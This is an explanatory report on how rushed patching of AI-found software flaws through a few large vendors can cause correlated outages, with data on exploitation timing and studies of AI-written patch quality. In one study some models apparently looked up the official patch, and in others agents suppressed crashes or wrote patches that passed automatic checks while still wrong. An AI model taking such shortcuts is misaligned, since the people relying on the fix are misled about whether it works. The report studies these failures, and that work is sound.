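# Correlated failure from AI-driven patching through a few large vendors

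## How a software fix reaches millions of machines

A patch, or fix, changes software to remove a fault. Many patches repair vulnerabilities (also called flaws), which are mistakes that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not allow, such as reading private files or taking control of the machine. The pace of patching changed in 2026. AI systems now find vulnerabilities faster than people can repair them, AI models write some of the repairs, and most repairs reach users through a few large suppliers. Sending out AI-generated fixes quickly through those suppliers may reduce attacks, but it may also disrupt many organisations at once.

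The tension between speed and safety in patching is older than AI. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it for a single organisation. Installing a patch quickly gives attackers less time but makes the patch more likely to disrupt the organisation's work. Testing first reduces the risk of disruption, but it gives attackers longer, takes up staff time and can still miss problems. NIST repeated the point in August 2025, when it revised its catalogue of security safeguards and added one for finding the root cause when an update fails.

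That advice treats each organisation as if it were choosing alone, but thousands of them may face the same patch on the same day. This creates a risk of correlated failure, in which failures in many organisations share a cause and so happen together more often than they would by chance. The risk grows with concentration, the degree to which many organisations depend on the same few suppliers. A hundred banks with a hundred different suppliers will fail on different dates, but if they share one supplier they can all fail on the same day, leaving no bank able to stand in for another.

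### From flaw to installed fix

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University, passes vulnerability reports between the people who find vulnerabilities and the vendors who must fix them. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* gives the usual order of events: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation (making and testing a fix), public awareness, and deployment. Elsewhere CERT/CC cautions that the phases can happen out of order or repeat within one case, as when every vendor that receives a report has to confirm it separately.

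Suppose several hundred banks use the same file-transfer server software to exchange payment files. When a file arrives, the software copies the file's name into a space in memory that holds 64 characters, without checking the name's length. An attacker who sends a longer name overwrites whatever lies next to that space, and a carefully built name can make the machine run the attacker's instructions.

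A researcher, an engineer at the vendor, a criminal, or an AI model working for any of them can find this flaw. If a criminal finds it first, nobody reports it, and the first sign may be an attack (called a "zero-day" attack). A researcher who finds it decides whom to tell and when. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the AI company's programme to search important software with its Claude Mythos Preview model, says the industry's convention is for finders to publish 90 days after discovery or, if a patch appears within that time, about 45 days after the patch. Reports can also wait in a queue. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed the findings Anthropic had revealed and counted 18 flaws that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them.

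Someone then has to decide whether each report is true and how urgent it is. Anthropic and six outside security firms checked 1,752 flaws that the model had rated serious. About one in ten were false alarms, and more than a quarter were real but less serious than the model had estimated. A vendor that skips this work may assign its best programmers to a false alarm or a minor flaw.

Next, a programmer writes the fix. At a commercial vendor this is an employee, but for open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, it is often a volunteer maintainer. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious bug found by its model at two weeks, and some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. The obvious fix for the file-transfer server is a tiny change that refuses any file whose name is longer than 64 characters, but this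 may not be enough. If a second routine copies folder names without checking their length and the programmer overlooks it, the banks will install the patch and believe they are safe while remaining open to attack.

The repair can also break something. A regression is something that worked before an update and no longer works after it. Suppose one bank has always given its nightly settlement file a 70-character name. On the first night after the update, the server refuses the file and the bank's payments stop. The bank will call the vendor by morning, while the vendor can still halt the update. A latent defect is a fault that an update introduces but that appears only later, under particular conditions. Suppose the new check writes a line to a log each time it refuses a file, and nothing ever empties the log. The server runs well for five months, then the disk fills and the server stops. By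 then, every customer has had the update for months.

The vendor decides how much to test a fix before releasing it, and each customer decides whether to test it again before installing it. The vendor's testers can't know that one bank uses 70-character names, but the bank could catch the problem by running one ordinary night's files through a spare copy of the server. Trials are unlikely to catch the problem with the log, because nobody runs one for five months. The time for trials is also shrinking. Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of the security company A Security, told Reuters in *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech outages* (2026) that companies now install urgent fixes in their most important systems within hours, often before they finish testing them, and that these fixes change components that everything else relies on.

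Once the vendor releases the patch, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the server, noticing the new length check, and working out what happens without it. Time to exploit is the time between a flaw or its fix becoming public and the flaw's first use in attacks. Customers that take longer than that to install the fix are exposed. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) warned in June that AI may shorten this time further. Vendors sometimes patch a flaw without publishing an advisory, which gives attackers less information but leaves customers with no reason to hurry.

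The patch travels through an update channel, the system through which a vendor sends changes to its customers' machines or to its own servers. Whoever controls the channel decides how fast the patch spreads. Souppaya and Scarfone distinguish distribution that the organisation controls from distribution that the vendor controls, for instance from the cloud. Either party can send the patch to every machine at once or use a staged rollout, which sends it to successively larger groups of machines and stops if a group shows trouble. The first small group is called the canary group. If its machines fail, the operator can order a rollback, which returns machines to the version they ran before the update. A canary group of ten banks would stop the faulty patch on its first night only if it included the bank with the long file name.

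Attackers also target the update channel. In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker reaches victims through a supplier's trusted software or updates, so the customers who patch fastest may be harmed first. Souppaya and Scarfone therefore advise organisations to confirm that a patch is authentic and unaltered before testing it, and again before installing it.

The deployer, CERT/CC's term for the organisation that runs the software, installs the fix. Deployers can have good reasons to wait, such as a scheduled maintenance window, other programs that must change first, or a manufacturer's certification. In the meantime, they can reduce the danger by switching off the vulnerable feature or putting a firewall in front of the machine. According to Verizon figures in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, organisations in 2025 fully fixed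 only 26% of the vulnerabilities on CISA's list of flaws that attackers have already exploited, and full fixes took a median of 43 days. CISA's June directive gives US federal agencies three days for the most dangerous cases.

An installed patch may not take effect until someone restarts the machine. It can also change security settings, opening a new hole while closing the old one. Staff may later restore an unpatched copy from a backup without noticing. Souppaya and Scarfone therefore include verification and monitoring as steps after installation, and add that monitoring how the patched software behaves can help reveal a malicious patch.

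### Code, content and control of the update

The patch to the file-transfer server changes code. Vendors also send configuration or content updates, which change the data or settings that software reads, such as a list of web addresses to block, a pattern for recognising new malware, or a limit on file size. They often send these faster than code and test them less, partly because data such as malware patterns goes stale quickly, and partly because changing data seems harmless compared with changing the program. But a program's behaviour depends on both, and a file that the code cannot handle can stop a machine just as bad code can. In July 2024, a content update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers across the world.

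The vendor of the file-transfer server might be able to use either route. It could send new code containing the length check, which each bank would test and install on a night of its choosing. Or, if the server already reads its limits from a settings file, the vendor could set the maximum name length to 64 on every server within minutes. The settings change closes the hole sooner, but it also causes a failure at the bank with the 70-character name, which has had no chance to test the change. Even a customer that deliberately runs one version behind on code may receive the newest settings at the same time as everyone else.

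Who operates the software matters just as much. A customer that runs a program on its own machines can delay an update, test it on a spare computer and keep the old version ready for a rollback, unless it has turned on automatic updates. With software as a service, the vendor runs the program on its own servers and installs every fix, and customers use the program over the internet. Souppaya and Scarfone consider moving to such services a way to transfer risk, and they recommend managed services where feasible to reduce patching.

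That is sensible advice for one organisation. The vendor can repair the flaw for every customer in an afternoon, and nobody waits 43 days. But customers can no longer refuse, delay or undo a change, and they rely on the vendor to stage the rollout. If most organisations in an industry take the advice and choose the same vendor, they become more likely to fail together, although each has less trouble with patching. Financial regulators formally designate some suppliers as critical third parties because many financial institutions depend on them. Vendors that patch for their customers are also under pressure to do it quickly. FedRAMP (2026), the programme through which the US government approves cloud services for federal use, told providers to adopt rules in line with CISA's directive by 7 December 2026.

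### What people mean by an "AI patch"

Public debate about AI-driven patching confuses several things. Slashdot's headline, *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026), suggests that AI wrote the patches, or perhaps installed them, but the *Washington Sun* report beneath it concerns attempts to fix vulnerabilities that AI had identified. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes for AI-found flaws*, distinguished the two. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, counted at least 25 nicknames for the phenomenon, including "Vulnpocalypse", which refers to the flaws, and "Patchmageddon", which refers to the fixes.

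AI may only find the flaw, leaving people to write, test and install the patch. In that case, AI contributes to any breakage only by adding to their workload. Forlini (2026) notes in *A failure of implementation* that Bank of America took on 1,000 contractors, on top of 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

An AI-written fix is a patch whose code was produced by an AI model, whether or not a person reviewed it. If an engineer asks a model to explain a bug but writes the repair herself, the fix is not AI-written. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet draw a similar line between AI-assisted and fully AI-generated patches in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. AI-written fixes can fail in ways already seen with the file-transfer server. According to Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, the model may repair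 a special case and leave the rest of the flaw, add a new vulnerability, or interfere with the program's normal work. Human programmers make the same mistakes, but AI-written fixes differ in how many can be produced in a night and in who looks at them.

For now, a person usually approves an AI-written fix before it is added to the software. Google DeepMind (2025) had human researchers review every patch from its CodeMender agent before submitting it to the software's maintainers. GitHub, the code-hosting company, sells a tool called Agentic Autofix that writes a fix and then reruns the project's tests on it. Marcelo Oliveira, a GitHub vice-president, told Zorz (2026, *GitHub Agentic Autofix*) that GitHub is responsible for the quality of the fixes it suggests, while customers decide which to accept into their code. How much protection this review gives depends on what the reviewer can see.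 Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches".

Automatic deployment means that an update installs itself without anyone at the receiving organisation approving it. This does not require AI. Phones and web browsers have updated themselves for years, mostly with code that people wrote. An AI-written fix may still wait weeks for a maintenance window.

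Finally, AI can cause a rushed fix even when a person writes the patch. Engineers who face a long queue of new flaws, and fear that attackers have equally good models, may cut testing short. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff do not always have time to test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can exploit the known flaws. Officials and executives gave much the same account of the outages of autumn 2026. Their account is evidence about AI-found flaws and hurried people, but it is little evidence about the quality of AI-written code.

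These problems need different remedies. Stricter review of model-written code would not help a bank whose own engineers wrote a bad patch in a hurry. A staged rollout limits the damage from a bad update, whoever wrote it, but leaves the machines updated last vulnerable for longer. When the problem is haste, it helps to know which fixes can wait. CISA examined the flaws at one large federal agency and found that 1% needed a fix within three days, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

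## AI-found flaws and the time left to fix them

How long a fix can safely wait depends on how soon attackers start using a flaw and how many flaws they ever use. Both were hard to judge in 2026. The number of publicly known flaws more than doubled in a year, and security researchers disagreed about whether attacks were rising with it.

### Mythos, Glasswing and the count of flaws

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. That month it also announced Project Glasswing and warned that AI-assisted discovery could help attackers hijack systems and steal data. In May it opened a public ledger of what the model had found. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), Anthropic reported 23,019 suspected flaws but listed only 1,611 of them in the ledger, and had added no more by July.

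Few repairs followed at first. Garrity (2026), a VulnCheck researcher who tracks Anthropic's disclosures, counted 27 patches by 21 July for the 1,611 findings, less than 2%, even though a 90-day deadline applied to them. The true number was probably higher, because VulnCheck also traced 126 of Anthropic's findings to records in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the international register of publicly disclosed flaws, and vendors usually publish a record once they have a fix. Still, if a serious bug takes two weeks to patch, as Anthropic estimated, most of the delay must have come before anyone started on the repair. More than 150 findings had also passed their disclosure deadline without Anthropic publishing them. Holding back the details protects users who have no fix to install, but it also prevents outsiders from telling which flaws are still open.

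*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with 442 CVE records by 9 November. That is about 0.5% of the year's total, so Glasswing alone did not cause the increase. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck thinks AI-assisted searching accounts for most of it, but many researchers and companies are doing that searching, with a variety of tools.

The total depends a little on who counts. VulnCheck had 100,222 records for 2026 on the afternoon of 13 November. The tracking site CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning, against 48,150 for the whole of 2025. Seven weeks earlier, CISA had put the year's count at just over 67,000, and Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that experts were then forecasting 96,000 for the full year. Growth had started before Mythos. The US national vulnerability database received a third more submissions in the first three months of 2026 than in the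 same months of 2025. The pace then picked up, and Google counted 10,740 disclosures in August, against 5,045 in January. Rosendahl (2026), in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*, put the total above 70,000 at the end of September, so the following six weeks must have added roughly 25,000.

Microsoft, for example, releases most of its security fixes once a month, on Patch Tuesday. Before June it averaged about 100 a month. In July it fixed 622, which Hendrix and Faler note was a record. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) counts 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Microsoft bundles most Windows fixes into one cumulative update, so a customer who wants one urgent fix usually has to install many others too, along with any problems they cause. Bank of America's 1,000 extra contractors give some idea of what this volume costs customers.

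These counts reflect recording practices as well as danger. According to Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of flaws and attacks, the CVE Program has allowed more organisations to issue numbers, so records would have grown somewhat even if the software had not changed. The counts also understate AI-found flaws, because cloud providers often fix them on their own servers without requesting a number, and CVE records have no standard label for them.

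### What a published fix gives away

Attackers can learn about a flaw from the changed code and from the vendor's advisory, which names the affected component and rates the flaw's severity. Researchers also often publish proof-of-concept code, a small demonstration that the flaw is real. Defenders need all of this too. Security researchers call a flaw an "n-day" once its vendor has disclosed and patched it, as opposed to a zero-day, which attackers use before the vendor knows of it.

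Studying a patch used to take skill and patience, which gave some protection to customers who were slow to install it. Google's researchers think AI may be removing that protection. Greig quotes them as saying that attackers may find it "more accessible or efficient" to have language models analyse patches, announcements and demonstration code than to look for new zero-days. Their figures are at least consistent with this possibility.

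Attackers can start using an AI-found flaw within days of its disclosure. An AI research agent called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and it was disclosed in February 2026. Google saw one group of attackers using the flaw within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven. They raised their privileges on the machines, copied data out and installed more malware. Individual cases can be even faster. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook*, Hido Cohen of the security firm Dream said his team had watched an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after disclosure and aim it at government customers.

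### How many flaws attackers use, and how soon

Google Threat Intelligence Group recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*, 2026). Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that the 141 exploited flaws were 0.23% of those disclosed in 2026, or about one in 431.

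Attacks on already patched flaws (n-days) account for most of the growth. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that the monthly average of exploited flaws rose from 10.5 in 2025 to 18 in 2026, and that zero-days among them rose from 8 to 11. That leaves about 2.5 n-days a month in 2025 and 7 in 2026. The numbers are small, but they nearly tripled, and prompt patching could have closed these flaws. August alone had 22 zero-days, which raised the 2026 average. The other seven months averaged between 9 and 10, not far above 2025.

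VulnCheck's share is several times larger than Google's. It counted 495 flaws that became known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVE records published in that period. VulnCheck draws on many more sources than Google, and a third of its 495 flaws are in website content-management systems, largely WordPress plug-ins. Many of the 495 also date from earlier years, so dividing them by this year's records compares two different sets of flaws. Zero Day Clock declines to divide the two counts. By either figure, attackers are known to use only a tiny fraction of disclosed flaws, though attacks often come to light months or years after disclosure.

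The share of CVEs that VulnCheck lists as exploited peaked at 2.7% in late 2023 and has since halved. Its count of exploited flaws still grew by 10% over the previous six months, while CVE records grew by 45%. A bank's exposure depends on the number of exploited flaws, and a lower share means it must sort through more records to find each one.

Flaws found by AI seem to be more serious than others, though so far attackers have not exploited them more often. Half of the flaws that Google judged were probably found by AI let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google attributes much of this difference to people using the tools on critical infrastructure. Of 1,061 AI-found flaws that VulnCheck checked against its list of exploited flaws, 14 (1.3%) were on the list, nearly the same as the rate for all flaws. Most of the 1,061 are recent, so attackers have had little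 time to use them. Google calls the exploitation of AI-found flaws an early indicator, not yet a trend.

Estimates of time to exploit vary widely, mostly because each source looks at different flaws. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began using in the third quarter of 2026 and found an average gap of three days from disclosure to attack (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) draws on attack reports from servers that run the company's free security software. Heaton (2026), in *The vulnerability that gets you is eight months old*, used CISA's list of exploited flaws and got a median of 242 days. The table gives the share of exploited flaws that attackers had already used by each point after publication.

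| Source and flaws covered | By the first day | By the first week | By the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdSec: 332 flaws reachable over the internet | 36% | 63% | 85% |
| Pogorelec, on Rapid7: 43 serious flaws | not given | 71% | not given |
| VulnCheck: 495 flaws, first half of 2026 | 23% | not given | 39% |
| Heaton: 1,732 flaws on CISA's list | 13% | 25% | 32% |

CISA's list makes attackers look slower than they are. Its dates record when CISA confirmed an attack, which can be long after the attack began. CISA also started the list only in November 2021 and filled it with flaws that attackers had already been using for years. Data on newly published flaws make attackers look faster than they are, because a flaw published this spring cannot yet show a two-year delay. CrowdSec also counts attempts, many of which fail. Its timetable is still more relevant to a server that faces the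 internet, because it leaves out flaws that an attacker could not reach from outside.

### Discovery without exploitation

Talos, the threat-research unit of the network company Cisco, has made the fullest case against alarm. Writing for Talos, Rosendahl compares CVE records for 2026, up 105% on a year earlier, with additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws, up 37%. Those additions had already grown by 30% the year before, so the rise in attacks looks much like a continuation of that trend. CISA listed 29% of 2026's exploited flaws on the day they were published, only two percentage points more than in 2025. If AI had given attackers many new zero-days, that share should have jumped.

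Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that attackers had exploited three of the 975 flaws Microsoft patched in September and one of the 1,415 it patched in October. The October figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Talos published it on 13 October, the day Microsoft released the fixes, so it can only count attacks made before then, not those made once attackers could study the fixes.

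Dontje also expects the surge in reported flaws to subside, reasoning that AI is working through decades of old code in widely used libraries, which contains a finite number of mistakes. Earlier jumps in reported flaws, which followed the discovery of a new kind of bug, levelled off in the same way. The prediction depends on developers also running AI checks on new code before they ship it, since otherwise they will add new flaws to the backlog. Cisco sells products meant to protect systems that are still waiting for a patch, so Talos has no obvious commercial reason to play the danger down.

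Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating-system kernel and still leads its development, has seen signs that the flood of patches has peaked, according to a 9 November headline in *The Register* that Hendrix and Faler include in their tally. Few people are better placed to judge the kernel, but his view may not apply to banking software or routers, and the total count passed 100,000 four days later. That same week, Jason Clinton, deputy chief information security officer at Anthropic, which sells the tools in question, said the worst was a few months off and "there won't be enough time to patch critical infrastructure". It is too early to know whether either forecast is right.

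Others accept that many more flaws are being found but doubt that attacks have surged too. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 says the surge in exploitation "hasn't materialized", and notes that only 8% of the threat reports his company tracked describe attackers using AI. VulnCheck concludes that the effect so far is real but modest. CrowdSec, however, reports that among the newly announced flaws it follows, the share that attackers used within 90 days rose from 8% in late 2024 to 67% in the second quarter of 2026. The 67% figure is based on only 42 flaws, and CrowdSec chooses which flaws to follow, so it is better read as a warning about internet-facing software than as a rate for flaws in general.

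Part of the dispute is over terminology. At the Black Hat security conference in August, Lindsey Cerkovnik, then a branch chief for vulnerability response at CISA, recalled a speaker at an earlier meeting who wanted to "kill the word 'vulnpocalypse'" because it was inaccurate. Her own objection was that a jokey name made a serious threat harder to act on and made it sound impossible to solve. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had chosen the drier "vulnerability patch wave" in May.

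### Waiting a day, a week or a month

Suppose 1,000 new flaws are found in the software one of the banks runs. At VulnCheck's rate, attackers will use about 14 of them against somebody. If those 14 follow CrowdSec's timetable, attackers will be using 5 by the end of the first day, 9 after a week and 12 after a month. If they follow the dates on CISA's list, attackers will be using 2 after a day and 4 or 5 after a month. At Google's rate, attackers will use only two of the 1,000. These figures give only a rough sense of scale, because they apply timetables from one set of flaws to a rate from another and count flaws used against anyone, not just this bank.

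A bank that waits one day to patch adds very little risk on nearly all of the thousand flaws. For the worst few, even patching immediately is too late, since attackers had used nearly a quarter of VulnCheck's exploited flaws by the day of publication. For those, the bank has to look for intruders as well as install the fix. In September, Citrix patched two exploited zero-days in its NetScaler network equipment. Charles Carmakal of the Google-owned security firm Mandiant advised customers to check for a break-in first, because a patch does not necessarily remove an attacker who is already inside.

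Once an update is delayed by a week, the kind of software starts to matter. By the seventh day, six groups were attacking BeyondTrust's customers. Of Rapid7's 43 flaws, 34 could be exploited without a password or a click from a user, so an attacker could directly target any exposed machine. VulnCheck found that attackers moved faster than average against security tools and device-management software, probably because these products run on many machines and have wide access to them. Delaying updates to these products is therefore riskier, even though a faulty update to them also breaks the most machines at once.

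If CrowdSec's 85% is roughly right, a month is too long to leave an internet-facing system unpatched. Yet most organisations take longer. Verizon found a median of 43 days in 2025, up from 32 the year before, according to Axios. The credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to exploit (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). VulnCheck's median time from publication to known exploitation is 80 days, down from 120 in 2025, so the typical organisation may now be patching at about the time the typical attack becomes known. For an organisation that far behind, applying the newest fixes a day sooner matters less than clearing the old ones, because 45% of the flaws on CISA's list had been public for more than a year before CISA confirmed an attack.

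Fixing the most severe flaws first helps, but it leaves many exploited flaws for later. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google rated 350 of August's disclosures high-risk, about 3% of the month's total. Flaws with that rating made up 75 of the 141 that attackers exploited between January and August, or just over half. A bank that rushed out only the high-risk fixes would have had a small fraction of the work and would have closed those 75 quickly, unless Google raised some of the ratings after the attacks began. It would have left the other 66 for later.

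## How often AI-written fixes work

A model can draft a repair in minutes for a few dollars, which is attractive to a vendor with hundreds of flaws waiting. A bad draft may leave the hole open or add a new one, which does no damage until an attacker finds it. Or it may break the software, as the length check did for the bank with the 70-character file name, and cause an outage without any attacker. Published success rates often combine these two kinds of failure, so estimating how much breakage AI-written fixes would add takes some care.

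### How a model writes and checks a fix

*Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (Team Atlanta, 2026) reports an experiment by Georgia Tech researchers that followed a typical procedure. An agent (a model that can read files, run commands and act on the results) receives a program's source code, an input that crashes the program, and the crash log. It looks for the cause and edits the code. The system then compiles the changed program, runs the project's existing tests and feeds in the crashing input again. If any step fails, the agent gets the error message and tries again, for up to three attempts in all.

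The agent first has to check that the input crashes the old version. If it doesn't, the new version surviving the same input is no evidence that the fix works. For the file-transfer server, the input might be a file with a 200-character name.

Compiling a patch shows only that the code is valid, and replaying the attack shows only that this one attack no longer works. A patch that refused names of exactly 200 characters would pass both checks, as would one that checked file names but not folder names. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the same weakness in AI patching tools, which can stop a crash without repairing the underlying bug. In *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of real flaws, checking only the known attack made agents look 1.83 times as successful, on average, as fuller checks did. At that ratio, an agent that appeared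 to fix 90 of 100 flaws would have fixed about 49.

The project's existing tests confirm only that the behavior its developers thought to check still works. If none of those tests uses a 70-character name, the faulty length check passes them all. Fixes also often come without a test for the flaw itself. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 fixes for published flaws and found that 70.2% contain no test files, so they include nothing a machine can run to check the program's corrected behavior.

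Meta (2025) added two stronger checks, fuzzing and differential testing, to AutoPatchBench, its benchmark for repairing crashes in C and C++ programs. Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of odd inputs and watches for crashes. It might well find the forgotten folder names, but it would miss a server that refuses a legitimate settlement file, because a refusal is not a crash. Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares their behaviour. It could catch the refused file if the inputs included a 70-character name. In a benchmark, one of the two versions can carry the official repair, but a newly found flaw has no official repair yet. The old version is an imperfect substitute because the fix is supposed to change some of the program's behaviour.

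The remaining check is for a person to review the patch. Mierczuk and colleagues argue that having AI write the patch then saves less work than it seems to, because a reviewer who understands a complex flaw well enough to judge a patch often understands it well enough to write one.

### Six hard flaws and 6,080 patches

The most quoted figures on AI-written fixes come from an August 2026 paper, the first project of Off-by-1 Labs, a research unit at 1Password, which sells password-management software. The researchers chose six serious flaws in open-source software, found in the Linux kernel, Google Chrome, the Exim mail server, the ActiveMQ messaging system, the Spring AI toolkit and Google's Gemini CLI coding tool. All six became public between 26 March and 12 May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the repairs in training. The researchers deliberately made the sample hard by choosing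 only flaws whose official repair touched several files, functions or code paths.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches for each flaw. The researchers varied how the models worked, from a single attempt to free exploration, and used nine sets of instructions, some of which gave wrong information about the cause or the right repair. They excluded 400 of the 6,480 patches because the model seemed to have looked up the official patch.

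According to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), 26.0% of the remaining 6,080 closed the flaw and left the program's behaviour otherwise unchanged. Another 20.1% closed the flaw but changed something unrelated, for example by rejecting valid as well as malicious input. The other 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. Most of these missed at least one route to the flaw, a group that TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* puts at 49.3% of all patches. A further 2.3% closed the old flaw but added a new one, and 2.2% added a new one without closing the old.

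The 20.1% is the study's closest measure of how often patches broke something, but it includes some changes that would not interrupt anyone's work. For example, replacing a list of permitted inputs with a list of forbidden ones weakens security without stopping a server. The figure also excludes patches that both missed the flaw and broke a feature, which the study counted in the 53.9%. The share of patches that broke something could therefore be higher or lower than a fifth.

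The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the researchers gave the models carefully checked information about the flaw and its repair, and fell to 15% when the information was wrong. Underhill (2026), in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, gives a different set of figures from the August paper: 65.0% success with correct guidance, 50.4% with none and 15.2% with wrong guidance. These seem to count any patch that closed the flaw, whether or not it changed the program's behaviour. Correct guidance therefore raised success by about 15 points, and wrong guidance lowered it by about 35. The models often followed a mistaken instruction even when the results of their own runs contradicted it. A vendor that passes an unchecked AI report straight to an AI fixer runs this risk, since the report may misstate the cause of the flaw.

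More than a third of the successful patches were also weak, because they blocked access to the dangerous code but left it in place. For the Spring AI flaw, both models often filtered certain characters out of users' input to keep malicious expressions from reaching the part of the program that runs expressions. Such a filter stops the attack the model was shown, but another attacker may find an input that gets through. The sound repair was to replace the part that runs expressions with a restricted version.

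### Objections to the study

Critics raised several objections to the study, some stronger than others. The simplest is that its sample was hard, consisting of six complicated flaws. The paper stated this clearly, but much of the press coverage left it out, and headlines such as "More than half of AI-generated patches are broken" presented the finding as if it applied to patches in general. Many real flaws need a change to only a line or two, like the length check, and Wheeler considers AI especially good at fixing those once it is told what to fix.

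The security firm Trail of Bits objected to the test conditions. In a review that Wheeler summarises, it found that some instructions told the models to apply the wrong fix or forbade them to run tests, and that the researchers had left the models' reasoning effort at its default setting. It counted 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) that blocked the supplied attack. Trail of Bits concedes that blocking one attack is not a full repair, so 86% is a generous upper bound. The firm also had an interest here, because the paper criticised two patches from Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that it helps to run. The wrong instructions explain less than Trail of Bits implies, since only 31% of fixes were clean even when the instructions were correct. The default effort setting may matter more. 1Password, which updated its work in October, accepts that the constraints it chose may have held the models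 back.

The grading is a more serious problem. The two models graded their own patches and each other's, and the researchers averaged the results. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), an openly hostile post, highlights what the paper's later pages disclose about the grading. The grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. Of 783 patches for the Linux flaw "Copy Fail", 248 introduced an off-by-one error (a miscount by one position), and the graders caught 24 of them. Counting the rest would raise the share of all patches that added a flaw from 4.5% to about 8%. The graders also passed many Chrome patches that had only moved the flaw elsewhere in the code.

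Both errors make the models look better, although the post cites them as grounds for dismissing the study. Correcting them would lower the share of clean fixes below 26%. The grader disagrees with people a third of the time, so it has probably also failed some good patches, and correcting that would raise the share. The 26.0% is best read as a rough figure, too imprecise to report to a decimal place.

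Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, criticizes the paper for arithmetic errors and for claiming that little earlier work existed, when academic researchers and Meta had published a good deal. Hussain worries more that 1Password's publicity led defenders to use the figures in their plans while more careful work went unnoticed. 1Password does not sell a patching tool, so it gains little directly from the models' failures, but a striking result was useful for launching its research unit. 1Password released all 6,480 patches and its grading software, so others can check the count.

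The study did not include Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*. Their makers say these models are much stronger at security work, and both companies have since released newer ones. An experiment that kept the flaws the same makes it easier to judge how much difference a better model makes.

### A broader set of flaws

The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested automated systems on flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source projects. Researchers can test newer models on 63 crashes from its 2025 final. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code tool, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, correctly fixed 33 of them (52%). In February 2026 Team Atlanta tested ten combinations of models and coding tools on the same crashes. The best fixed about 45 (71%) and the weakest about 36 (57%).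 The choice of model mattered more than the tool, and upgrading from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 alone clearly improved results.

Team Atlanta's researchers read all 630 patches themselves instead of having models grade them. Depending on the combination, 20% to 40% of the patches that passed every automatic check were still wrong, and a vendor that relied on those checks would ship them. Each combination was run only once, so a difference of a few patches could be due to chance.

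There were 145 such patches, some with more than one kind of mistake. In 55 of them, about 9% of all 630 attempts, the patch changed or broke the program's normal behaviour. Several agents, for example, correctly added a check for a missing value but then made the function stop before finishing its work. A mistake like this can stop a payment run. Most of the other mistakes left some danger in place. In 38 patches the agent suppressed the crash without fixing its cause, for instance by enlarging a memory space when the real fault was a miscalculated length. Another 28 added a check that was too weak. Agents also trusted the length given in a packet, which an attacker controls, and allowed some uses of a feature that the correct repair switches off entirely. The 145 bad patches fell on only 34 of the flaws, so a second model's approval is weaker evidence than it appears to be.

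Comparing several attempts helped. When Team Atlanta had three agents each write a patch and used a model to choose the best, the chosen patches were generally at least as good as the best single agent's. Using more than three candidates did not reliably improve the results.

PatchBench uses real C and C++ flaws, so a model may have memorised the published repair. About one in four of the agents' fixes were memorised, and memorised fixes won't help a bank repair a newly found flaw. Wheeler reports that agents succeeded roughly half the time after Shen and colleagues corrected for memorisation and checked that each patch removed the flaw and kept the program working. The best agent solved 59% of the 213 tasks, and 67 tasks were not solved by any agent.

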